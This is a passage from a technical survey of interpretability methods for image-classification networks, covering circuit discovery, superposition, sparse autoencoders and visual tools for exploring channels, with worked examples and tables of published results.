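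A photograph usually contains several concepts, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) looks for a separate circuit for each. The method starts with "root" channels whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% compared with other images. It works upwards from each root, setting the channel to zero and measuring how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls. Each channel's score is its share of the total fall. If three channels fall by 6, 3 and 1, and a fourth rises by 2, their scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

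The program links two channels only if their score is unusually high and the images that activate them most overlap more than average. It requires both because unrelated channels can also affect each other. It measures the overlap as the proportion of the lower channel's top images that also appear among the upper channel's. The program then repeats the procedure from each newly linked channel until there is nothing left to link.

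The program found 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. It found 11 for a window screen and 20 for another photograph. People could probably look through these, since each is a diagram with four example images per channel. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% considered the connections appropriate, which shows that the diagrams look reasonable but not that they are correct.

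Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by removing their channels and measuring how far the class score fell on average across 100 photographs. For comparison, they removed the same number of channels from outside the circuits or at random.

| Network | Original score | Circuits removed | Same number removed outside them | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
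| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that matter. But the method starts from unusually active channels, and removing those would probably hurt more than removing random ones even if every link in the diagrams were wrong. A comparison with equally active channels outside the circuits would have been more informative. The test also doesn't show whether the circuits could produce the score by themselves. Kwon and colleagues tested the links separately, by removing and adding them in order of their scores, but only in the last block of ResNet-50, where the method of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better.

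The most useful result concerns a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 classified as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues extracted the circuits for this photograph and switched them off one at a time. The score for "schipperke" rose most when they switched off a circuit whose example images looked like soccer balls. It also rose when they doubled the activations in a circuit for schipperke-like features. As with the dog's ear that VGG-16 mistook for a cat's, the explanation led to an experiment that supported it.

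Searches like these also work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch use information from the others. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes both nodes and links to get a small circuit for a single image, such as one of a school bus. However, the nodes in this circuit are learned concepts rather than channels.

### Circuits that stay the same when the images change

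A search for a crocodile circuit using 50 photographs should find the same circuit if one photograph is replaced. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Certified Circuits* that existing searches often find a different one. They repeat the search many times on random subsets of the photographs and keep only the channels it almost always finds.

The program starts with 50 photographs of one ImageNet category. In each of 1,000 repetitions, it deletes each photograph with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20, and runs an ordinary search on the rest. It then certifies a channel as part of the circuit if the evidence shows that the search would include it more than 95% of the time, and as outside the circuit if the evidence shows that the search would leave it out more than 95% of the time. It abstains on the other channels and leaves them out of the circuit too.

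The number of changes to the collection that a certified decision can withstand is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

where τ is the required agreement and p the probability of deleting a photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1. A user can add, delete or replace one photograph without reversing any certified decision, with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee doesn't cover the channels on which the program abstained, so one of those could still enter the circuit.

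The guarantee gets stronger with more photographs. If p is 0.99, the decisions can withstand 59 changes, but deleting 99% of 50 photographs leaves almost none for the search. With 1,000 photographs per category, the circuits still worked well at this setting. The extra computation is small because the program calculates the scores for each photograph only once. A thousand repetitions take 2.4 seconds, and a single search takes one second.

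Anani and colleagues tested 100 categories on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. In ResNet-101 they considered 3,840 channels at the ends of four blocks. The table shows the most accurate circuits, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs unusually hard for classifiers.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Channels kept | ImageNet-A accuracy | Channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
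| Whole network | 78% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Ordinary circuits | 83% | 70.0% | 60% | 40.0% |
| Certified circuits | 95% | 33.6% | 94% | 34.2% |

Part of the network can be more accurate than the whole because the researchers test each circuit only on photographs of its own category. A circuit that labeled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. Removing the evidence for other categories therefore helps on this test, whether or not it helps to explain the network.

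The circuits therefore don't reproduce the network's behaviour very faithfully. If a circuit is right on 94% of the ImageNet-A photographs and the network on 7%, they must disagree on at least 87% of them. Someone who wants to know why the network fails to recognise a crocodile can't learn it from a circuit that succeeds. The circuits and the network also disagree on at least 17% of the ordinary photographs, even though the researchers tested the circuits on the same images they had used to find them.

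A third of 3,840 channels is still about 1,300, which would take nearly three working days to look at. The certificate doesn't explain how the channels work together, but it makes the list more reliable and seems to remove some misleading channels. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels the program abstained on responded to hands and wrists.

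### Proving that a circuit agrees with the network

A circuit can match the network on every test image and still fail when a few pixels change slightly. Hadad and colleagues rule this out with a verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a region. They join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier then has to prove that their scores for the correct category differ by no more than a fixed tolerance, however the pixels change within a small range.

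The search considers each part once and removes it only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. Each circuit covers three images of the same category and the region around each. (TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft taxi, outputs a number instead of a category.) The table compares these circuits with those from an ordinary search, which checks only the three images.

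| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that agree across the region | Proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 channels | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 channels | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 channels | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

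In every row, more than half of the ordinary circuits fail, yet the proven ones are only slightly larger. A person could look at 19 channels in well under an hour. The proofs are the strongest evidence of faithfulness that any of these methods provides, although they cover only tiny changes to three images.

The method is difficult to use on large networks. A proof for the CIFAR-10 network takes roughly 13,000 times as long as an ordinary search, which takes about a third of a second or less on the networks tested. VGG-16 has almost 60 times as many channels as the CIFAR-10 network, and its input images have 49 times as many pixels. The time for an exact proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so a faster computer alone wouldn't be enough. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that current verifiers can't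 handle the most advanced models.

Software can also prove that a circuit works whatever realistic values replace the removed channels. On CIFAR-10, these circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 channels, so the explanation can omit very little. Ordinary searches in the same experiment kept almost as many, 65.1 when they replaced the removed channels with zeros and 64.1 when they used averages, so the guarantee wasn't the main reason for the size. But fewer than half of the circuits from ordinary searches still worked when other values replaced the removed channels.

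If a circuit has to satisfy both guarantees over suitable regions, adding a part to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that it is then enough to try removing each part once to find a circuit from which no other part, or group of parts, can be removed. A different circuit in the network could still be smaller.

### Different searches find different circuits

A simplified version of an example from Hadad and colleagues shows why a network may not have one correct circuit. Suppose three channels add x, −x and x to a score, so the total is x. Removing the first or the third leaves 0, and removing the second leaves 2x. Every removal changes the score, so a program that tests channels by removing one at a time will keep all three. Yet the first channel alone gives x, and so does the third, so two circuits with no channel in common both reproduce the score.

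So if two programs return different circuits, neither is necessarily wrong, because the network may do the same thing in more than one way. But a person who sees only one circuit will probably believe that it is the way the network works.

The replacement value also affects which channels a search keeps. In the small filter with inputs A and B, replacing either input with zeros lowers the output by 40, but using the input's average instead lowers it by only 19 for A and 27 for B. A search that allows a drop of at most 20 would keep both channels if it used zeros, but only B if it used averages.

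Results also depend on how the program scores the channels. Anani and colleagues certified circuits for the same ImageNet categories with three different scores. Ranking channels by relevance to the category kept 33.6% of them, ranking by activation kept 50.2%, and a third score, based on each channel's rank within single images, kept 58.5%. Even if the smallest circuits lay entirely inside the largest, they would include at most about 57% of the largest circuits' channels. Certification stabilises the result of one kind of search (40 runs with the same images produced circuits that overlapped by 97% on average), but different kinds of search still produce different circuits.

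Finally, the circuit that the software finds depends on the images used to find it. Hamblin and colleagues studied an AlexNet channel that detects concentric circles, and pruned it separately for two arcs at different angles. The two circuits shared less than 10% of their links. Each still responded to its arc at different sizes, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Another channel responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. The circuits for these two responses shared most of the first layer and then diverged, so a circuit that preserved one response largely lost the other. When the researchers instead split the same images into two random groups, the resulting circuits were nearly identical.

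These differences are informative because they show that one channel can do several jobs by separate routes. It is more worrying when a circuit changes between equivalent sets of images. Anani and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that circuits in language models changed markedly when they only reworded the prompts. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that measures of faithfulness depended on how researchers carried out the evaluation. A circuit is therefore hard to interpret without its images, replacement values and scoring method, and the sizes of two circuits should be compared only after checking that these match.

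### How many circuits a whole network would need

Each search finds one circuit, so explaining a whole network takes many searches. One could find a circuit for every channel, or for every category, as *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) set out to do for AlexNet. The table estimates how much a person would have to read for VGG-16 if its circuits were as small as some of those above, again assuming one link or channel a minute.

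| Circuits | Size of each | Total to look at | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each of 4,224 channels | At most 13 links | About 54,000 links | 113 working days |
| One for each of 4,224 channels | 0.1% of the links that lead to it | About 2.3 million links | 19 years |
| One for each of 1,000 categories | 33.6% of the channels | About 1.4 million channels | 12 years |

The first row is probably far too optimistic, because it assumes that every channel is as simple as the magenta dot detector, however many layers lie below it. The second row is more realistic about size, but many channels would lose their original response with so few links. Its total also exceeds the number of links in VGG-16, because the same link can belong to thousands of circuits and is counted each time. Reading every link in the network once would take only 14 years.

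We could merge the circuits and look at each link or channel once. In the last row, that would leave at most 4,224 channels, which would take up to nine working days to inspect. But the merged circuits would be much the same as the whole network, and we would still need a list of the channels in each category. A computer can easily store these lists, and a person can look up the one they need.

Separate circuits for different images would increase the totals again. The circle detector has different circuits for different angles, and Kwon and colleagues find 11 to 20 circuits in a single photograph. The list has no obvious end, because a user can always choose another set of images.

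Automatic search is more practical for a single question, such as why a network mistook a schipperke for a soccer ball. A gradient-based search takes seconds or minutes, and a person then has to read only the circuits for that photograph. They still have to work out what each channel in those circuits represents, which is difficult if a channel responds to both terriers and metal cylinders.

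## Are single channels the right units to explain?

The AlexNet channel for terriers and metal cylinders is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. A clearer example is channel 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, or 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The feature visualisation of 4e:55 shows a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues don't think they have something in common that people overlook.

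Researchers disagree about how common such channels are. After studying single channels for thousands of hours, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical channel, "or in some cases" another direction (a weighted combination of a layer's channels), is understandable. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for concepts inside networks, treats the understandable filters in Inception's early layers as a lucky exception. The two views may be closer than they sound, since directions could be understandable even if most single channels are confusing.

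### Superposition

InceptionV1 has a car detector in layer mixed4c, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several channels that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. It had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture can't be due to difficulty telling them apart.

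Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets a network use fewer channels. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, a later layer can still distinguish between them.

For example, four channels can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair of channels. "Car" might activate channels 1 and 2, "dog" channels 1 and 3, and "boat" channels 3 and 4. The next layer has one detector per concept, which adds the concept's two channels and a bias of −1. In a photograph of a car, channels 1 and 2 have the value 1. The car detector gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the other five give 0, because each shares at most one channel with "car".

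Six concepts thus fit into four channels without errors, but each channel has three meanings. The scheme fails when concepts occur together. A photograph of a car and a boat activates all four channels, and all six detectors respond. 512 channels form 130,816 pairs, so a wide layer has room for far more concepts than channels as long as few of them occur at once.

Superposition misleads anyone who explains a network's decision channel by channel. A photograph of a car would activate the dog channels, and someone who looked up those channels in a catalogue would conclude that the network had used evidence for a dog.

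### Why one link becomes 25

When two channels have five meanings each, the 25 connections between those meanings are hard to separate because they share a single grid of weights. The same weights apply no matter which meaning activated the lower channel. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a channel for animal heads makes sense for cat faces, but it also passes on the signal from car fronts, which other channels have to cancel. We can't tell from the weight alone which combination of meanings it is for.

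If every channel in VGG-16 had five meanings, its 1,634,304 linked pairs would stand for 40.9 million connections between meanings. At one a minute, a person would need 340 working years instead of 14. Every path passes through 13 channels, so the number of paths would grow by a factor of 5¹³, to about 2.5×10⁴⁰. (Five is only an illustration, not a measurement.)

### Concepts that need several channels

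A single concept can also involve many channels. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) tested how well one channel represents a concept compared with a weighted combination of all the channels in its layer. It used the images from Network Dissection, in which people had marked the regions for each concept.

For each concept, they first picked the single channel whose strongest 0.5% of values best matched the marked regions. They then learned one weight for every channel in the layer and predicted the regions from

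M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where channel k exceeds its threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In a second task, they used each channel's average value to predict only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single channel in AlexNet, on images they had not used for learning.

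| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the concept's region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Decide whether the concept is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a single channel is itself a combination with all other weights set to zero. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or very small objects. The size of the gain is better evidence. Combinations did two to four times as well as single channels in networks trained on labelled photographs, including VGG-16's conv5_3, and five to six times as well in networks trained without labels.

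The number of channels needed depended on the concept. Fong and Vedaldi used only the most heavily weighted of conv5's 256 channels and found that the match with the marked regions was best with 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. A person who wants to see how AlexNet represents "dog" would therefore have to look at about 16 pictures.

Many channels were also the best match for several concepts. Channel 66 in conv5 seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helps mark sheep, horses and cows. Some channels in every layer were the best match for dozens of concepts, while many others were the best match for none.

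A learned combination of channels shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that combination. Still, the result fits the removal experiments on VGG-16, in which Bau and colleagues had to remove about 20 channels before the network stopped recognising ski resorts.

### Whether networks need selective channels

Researchers like to study channels that respond mainly to one category, because they are easy to describe. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether a network needs such channels at all. They measured a channel's class selectivity as

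SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activation for the category that activates it most and μ₂ its average for all the others. A channel that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Removing selective channels from a trained network can't settle the question, because other channels may do the same job and hide the effect. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all channels, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

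| Network and photographs | Selectivity reduced by a factor of | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2 percentage points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 | About −2 points |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| Similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | About −1 point |

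Rewarding selectivity during training reduced accuracy in all three networks, even when the reward was small. In ResNet-18, a large reward reduced accuracy from about 52% to about 25%.

The selectivity could have moved from single channels to combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combination. They found that its selectivity had fallen too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So near the output, a network can apparently keep its category information in combinations of channels even when its single channels show little of it.

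This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need selective channels. But these networks were trained differently from ordinary ones, so an ordinary network may still use the selective channels it has. Class selectivity also differs from readability. A curve detector is easy to describe but would score low on selectivity, because curves appear in photographs of nearly every category.

### Can we trust a channel's picture?

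People need a picture to name a channel, even one with a single meaning. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show whatever they want. In one example, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has the visualisation of a doughnut detector.

They started with a feather unit F and a doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for artificial images. Two further units combine these, with k a very large number:

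B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit that changes a unit's feature visualisation without changing its response to photographs. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph and, if it is, outputs the original unit's response. Feature visualisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, so the circuit outputs a different unit's response instead. When they did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the second unit's response with a fixed pattern, and made the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

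A second trick needs no classifier. It adds a unit with a negative bias large enough to keep it at zero for every photograph. Feature visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the added unit becomes active only during visualisation, when it determines the result. This method gave all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

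Even in a network that nobody has sabotaged, a visualisation of "cat" may not activate the same channels as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by visualising the category units of an unmodified InceptionV1 and comparing activations layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

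So a visualisation of "cat" reaches the cat unit largely by a different route from an image of a real cat. This matters a great deal for explanations that trace routes through the network. However, the test covers only category units at the top of the network, and a curve detector in an early layer has fewer layers below it in which the routes could differ.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the most and least activating images can't reliably predict a unit's response to other images unless we already know a lot about the unit. For example, suppose one unit computes 0.9x + 0.1y from two pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and another computes 0.1x + 0.9y. Both outputs are highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black, so the units' visualisations are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first unit outputs 0.9 and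 the second outputs 0.1.

One can object that this asks too much, since no researcher expects a single picture to predict every response. Olah and colleagues use visualisations to establish a cause, because everything in the picture is there to raise the activation, and photographs to see what the channel does in practice. For curve detectors, they also use the weights, drawn stimuli and other evidence. The doughnut example weakens the first part of this defence, because the doughnut does activate A, but only in images that no camera would take. Checking A's responses to photographs would reveal this limitation.

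Geirhos and colleagues don't reject feature visualisation either. They recommend it for exploring a network, always together with real images, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They add that others have found ways to manipulate the most activating photographs too.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

A polysemantic channel's different responses probably have different causes. Cat faces should activate 4e:55 through channels for eyes and whiskers, and car fronts through other channels. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses these differences to split a channel into several "virtual" ones.

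They take the 100 images that activate the channel most. For each image, they multiply the activation of every channel in the layer below by the gradient, much as Cheng and colleagues do in the decomposition tree. This gives a list of contributions for each image, and a clustering program sorts the lists into groups, usually two. Each group becomes a virtual channel with its own example images. A new image belongs to the virtual channel whose typical contributions are closest to its own.

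Dreyer and colleagues grouped images by the contributions to a channel's activation, which in one ResNet channel separated hairy dogs from mazes. They tested the method on the last layer of channels in three ResNets, using CLIP to measure how similar the images in each group looked. The groups were more distinct than when they clustered images by the activations of the channel's own layer. Those activations depend on everything in the photograph, so for a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also change with any aeroplane or boat, while the contributions to the channel mostly don't.

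The user has to choose the number of groups, and the program will split a channel even if it has only one meaning. The test also relies on CLIP's similarity scores instead of people's judgements. A more basic limitation is that the method works on one channel at a time. If a network spreads "car" over six dog channels, splitting all six would produce six separate car channels and no sign that they belong together.

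### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder deals with both problems by replacing all the channels of a layer at once. At each position of the photograph, VGG-16's conv5_3 has 512 values, which form a list h. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual form, which amounts to

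z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b)), ĥ = W_d z + b′

Each entry of z is the activation of one direction, each column of W_d is the direction itself, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b and b′ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every activation, so most directions stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A common variant, Top K, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

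The toy layer with four channels shows why this can undo superposition. A car gives h = (1, 1, 0, 0). If the directions were the channels, two of them would be active, with a total activation of 2. A single direction of length 1 that points halfway between channels 1 and 2 can produce the same h with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary of six directions, one for each concept. But the penalty can't show that a car and a boat are present together, because (1, 1, 1, 1) is the sum of two concepts in three different ways, all with the same total activation.

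In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which the Circuits project had catalogued by hand. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many directions as its layer had channels. She found curve detectors at orientations for which the network has no single channel, and confirmed them with drawn curves. The Circuits project had studied curve detectors more closely than any other family, but its catalogue of them was incomplete because the missing ones could not be found by looking at one channel at a time.

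The autoencoders also split several confusing channels. The project had been unable to classify channel 44 in the second layer, and Gorton found that it contributes to directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns. Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each curve, but kept a third direction that responds to both. With a larger λ, this third direction became weaker and the other two stronger, so the list of concepts in a layer depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

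Gorton describes her work as a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a systematic comparison. InceptionV1 layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton had assumed that each concept stays within one branch, but later found many that extend across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found examples of superposition across layers as well, and concluded that researchers still lack an overview of the whole network.

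Directions need names, just as channels do, but the images that activate them most can be uninformative if the concept has no definite place in the picture. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives an image encoder a blank white image, switches on one direction, and has a language model describe the encoder's output. This tests the direction's effect rather than what activates it, although a blank image with one concept switched on is also unlike any photograph.

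### Different runs find different concepts

Everyone who studies conv5_3 in the same trained network studies the same 512 channels, but two people who each train a sparse autoencoder on that layer may get different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of the pairs, where an average of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical. The table gives results for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions.

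| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Top K | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

In one pair of runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in the other. An explanation that relies on such a concept may reflect the random seed as much as the network.

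Fel and colleagues' remedy is the archetypal autoencoder, which requires every direction to lie close to a weighted average of activations that the network produces. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that its runs agree because they all start from the same dictionary. They tested this on DINOv2 with photographs of rabbits, using a distance that is lower when two runs are more alike.

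| Dictionary | Distance between runs | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the shared start is enough to explain the agreement. Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal runs from different dictionaries in a language model. These runs became more alike during training, but more slowly than ordinary ones. The vision test covers only one category and one set of training choices, so the constraint could help elsewhere. But the test makes it hard to accept the 0.93 in the first table as evidence that independent runs learn the same concepts.

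### What the reconstruction leaves out

The fact that a dictionary reconstructs 89.5% of the variance doesn't show how much the missing 10.5% matters, because a small difference in activation might determine which of two dog breeds the network predicts.

Fel and colleagues checked whether dictionaries contain the directions that the classifier uses. For each category, they compared the weights in the network's final layer with the closest direction in the dictionary, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. In ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, Top K dictionaries averaged about 0.17, whether they had 512 directions or 32,000. In ResNet-50, they scored between 0.23 and 0.33. Archetypal dictionaries scored higher, up to 0.56 and 0.62 in the two networks. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the method has advantages beyond stability.

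A low score isn't necessarily a fault. If a dictionary splits "ski resort" into snow, mountains, houses and trees, no single direction will match the category, and a person may find the four parts more useful. Another test avoids this problem because the right answer is known. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and looked for a direction that indicated whether a given object was present. For ResNet-50, the Top K dictionary was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 82.9% for principal component analysis, a much older and simpler method, and 96.0% for the archetypal dictionary.

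### More units, fewer of them active

Cleaner units are more numerous. If a dictionary is k times as wide as the layer, there are k times as many units to name. If the layer below has such a dictionary too, there are k² times as many possible links. For k = 5, this is a factor of 25, the same as for two channels with five meanings each. The connections were there before, and the dictionary only separates them. (Calculating the weight between two directions takes an extra step, because the network's own weights link channels, and a simple multiplication ignores the ReLU in between.)

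VGG-16's conv5_3 and conv5_2 have 512 channels each and 262,144 links between them. With k = 8, the largest factor Gorton used, each layer would have 4,096 directions, with 16,777,216 possible links between the two layers. At one a minute, a person would need nine working days instead of one to look at all the directions in one layer, and 140 years instead of two to look at all the links.

In return, most of the directions are inactive at any one position, so a person explaining one photograph can ignore them. How much this helps depends on how many remain active. The table assumes that half the channels are active and compares them with two dictionaries, one with 10% of its directions active, as in Fel and colleagues' comparison, and one with 20 directions active, as in Brzozowski and Chung's language-model experiment, which also used 4,096 directions.

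| Units | Number in each layer | Possible links | Active at one position | Links between active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 512 | 262,144 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Directions, 10% active | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 410 | 168,100 |
| Directions, 20 active | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 20 | 400 |

The dictionary gives a person more to look at than the channels did if 10% of its directions are active, but if only 20 are active at each position, a person can go through the links between two positions in less than a working day. Fewer active directions usually mean a worse reconstruction, though, so the shorter explanation also leaves out more of what the network computed. Conv5_3 has 196 positions, each with its own 20 active directions, which makes up to 3,920 features for the photograph when each position is counted separately.

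Sparse dictionaries don't make the full tree readable either. If only 20 directions were active in each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, and we followed one position in each, there would still be 20¹³ paths, or about 8×10¹⁶. That is far fewer than the 2×10³¹ paths through single channels, but a person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 700 billion years.

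## What can be shown to people instead of every channel?

Sparse dictionaries give people cleaner units to look at, but more of them than there were channels. Most designers of visual displays have instead merged channels, reducing a layer of 512 to a handful of groups, a small graph or a map. The best-known displays date from 2016 to 2024, and several were built for InceptionV1. They are now outdated, but newer tools still use many of the same steps.

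### Clusters of channels

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presented CNNVis, a display for experts who design and debug networks. CNNVis divides the network at each pooling step and shows one layer from each part. For VGG-16 it would show five layers, as in the tree of Cheng and colleagues. A user can expand a part to see its other layers.

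Within a layer, CNNVis groups channels that respond to the same categories. For each category, it averages each channel's activation over that category's training images, then clusters the channels by these averages. With the categories car, truck and dog, channels that average (5, 4, 0) and (4, 5, 0) would probably end up together, and a channel that averages (0, 1, 6) would not. The user sees each cluster as a box of image patches that activate its most typical channels.

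The method assumes that channels with similar activations have similar roles. But a channel that detects wheels and one that detects shiny paint could have nearly the same average activations for all three categories. Using more categories makes such coincidences rarer. The averages also don't show where in the image a channel was active.

CNNVis simplifies the links too. It averages the positive and the negative weights between two clusters separately, because weights of 4 and −4 would otherwise cancel and look like no link. It then looks for sets of clusters that all connect to each other with similarly large weights, and draws their links through a shared node. This replaces the 12 links between three lower clusters and four higher ones with seven lines. CNNVis hides small weights unless the user asks for them.

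The user or the clustering program sets the number of clusters. Ten in each of five VGG-16 layers would make 50 clusters and 400 links between neighbouring layers. At one a minute, a person could look through all the clusters and links in a working day.

The evidence for CNNVis comes from case studies with six experts, three of whom co-wrote the paper. In one, an expert had a network whose training had got stuck. He saw in the display that most weights were negative and that more and more channels were zero for every category towards the top of the network. A ReLU that always outputs zero also stops the weights below it from changing. He added a step that rescales the values before each ReLU, and the network then trained to an error of 9.43%. The display was useful for debugging, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a cluster could replace its channels without changing the network's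 output.

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups channels that detect the same concept. It groups channels in a layer if the same parts of the same images activate them. Comparing every pair of channels within each layer of VGG-16 would take 903,104 comparisons, each over a large set of images, so it uses a shortcut called min-hashing.

In its basic form, min-hashing shuffles the images and records, for each channel, the first one that activates it strongly. The chance that two channels record the same image equals the number of images that strongly activate both, divided by the number that strongly activate at least one. If each channel has ten such images and they share eight, the chance is 8/12, so their records will match in about two out of three shuffles. The program can then look for groups among the channels whose records often match.

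Without using a photograph, a user can also click on a group to set all values in its feature maps to 1 and see which groups in later layers respond. This shows what a group can trigger, although no real image would activate it equally everywhere. People still have to name the groups, and the program can't split a channel with several meanings, so channel 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, would go into a single group.

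### A few groups for one photograph

A person who wants to explain one photograph doesn't need groups that work for all of them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, therefore compute new groups for every image. They write a layer's activations as a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximate it by a product of two smaller tables:

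A ≈ UV

Each row of V describes a group by how much of each channel it contains, and the matching column of U shows how strongly that group is present at each position. Non-negative matrix factorisation searches for the U and V that make the squared error smallest, with no negative entries allowed. It suits activations after a ReLU because they are never negative.

In the invented layer below, four channels and four positions reduce to two groups. The dog group is 2 parts ear and 1 part snout, and the car group is 1 part wheel and 3 parts window.

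| Position | Ear | Snout | Wheel | Window | Dog group | Car group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

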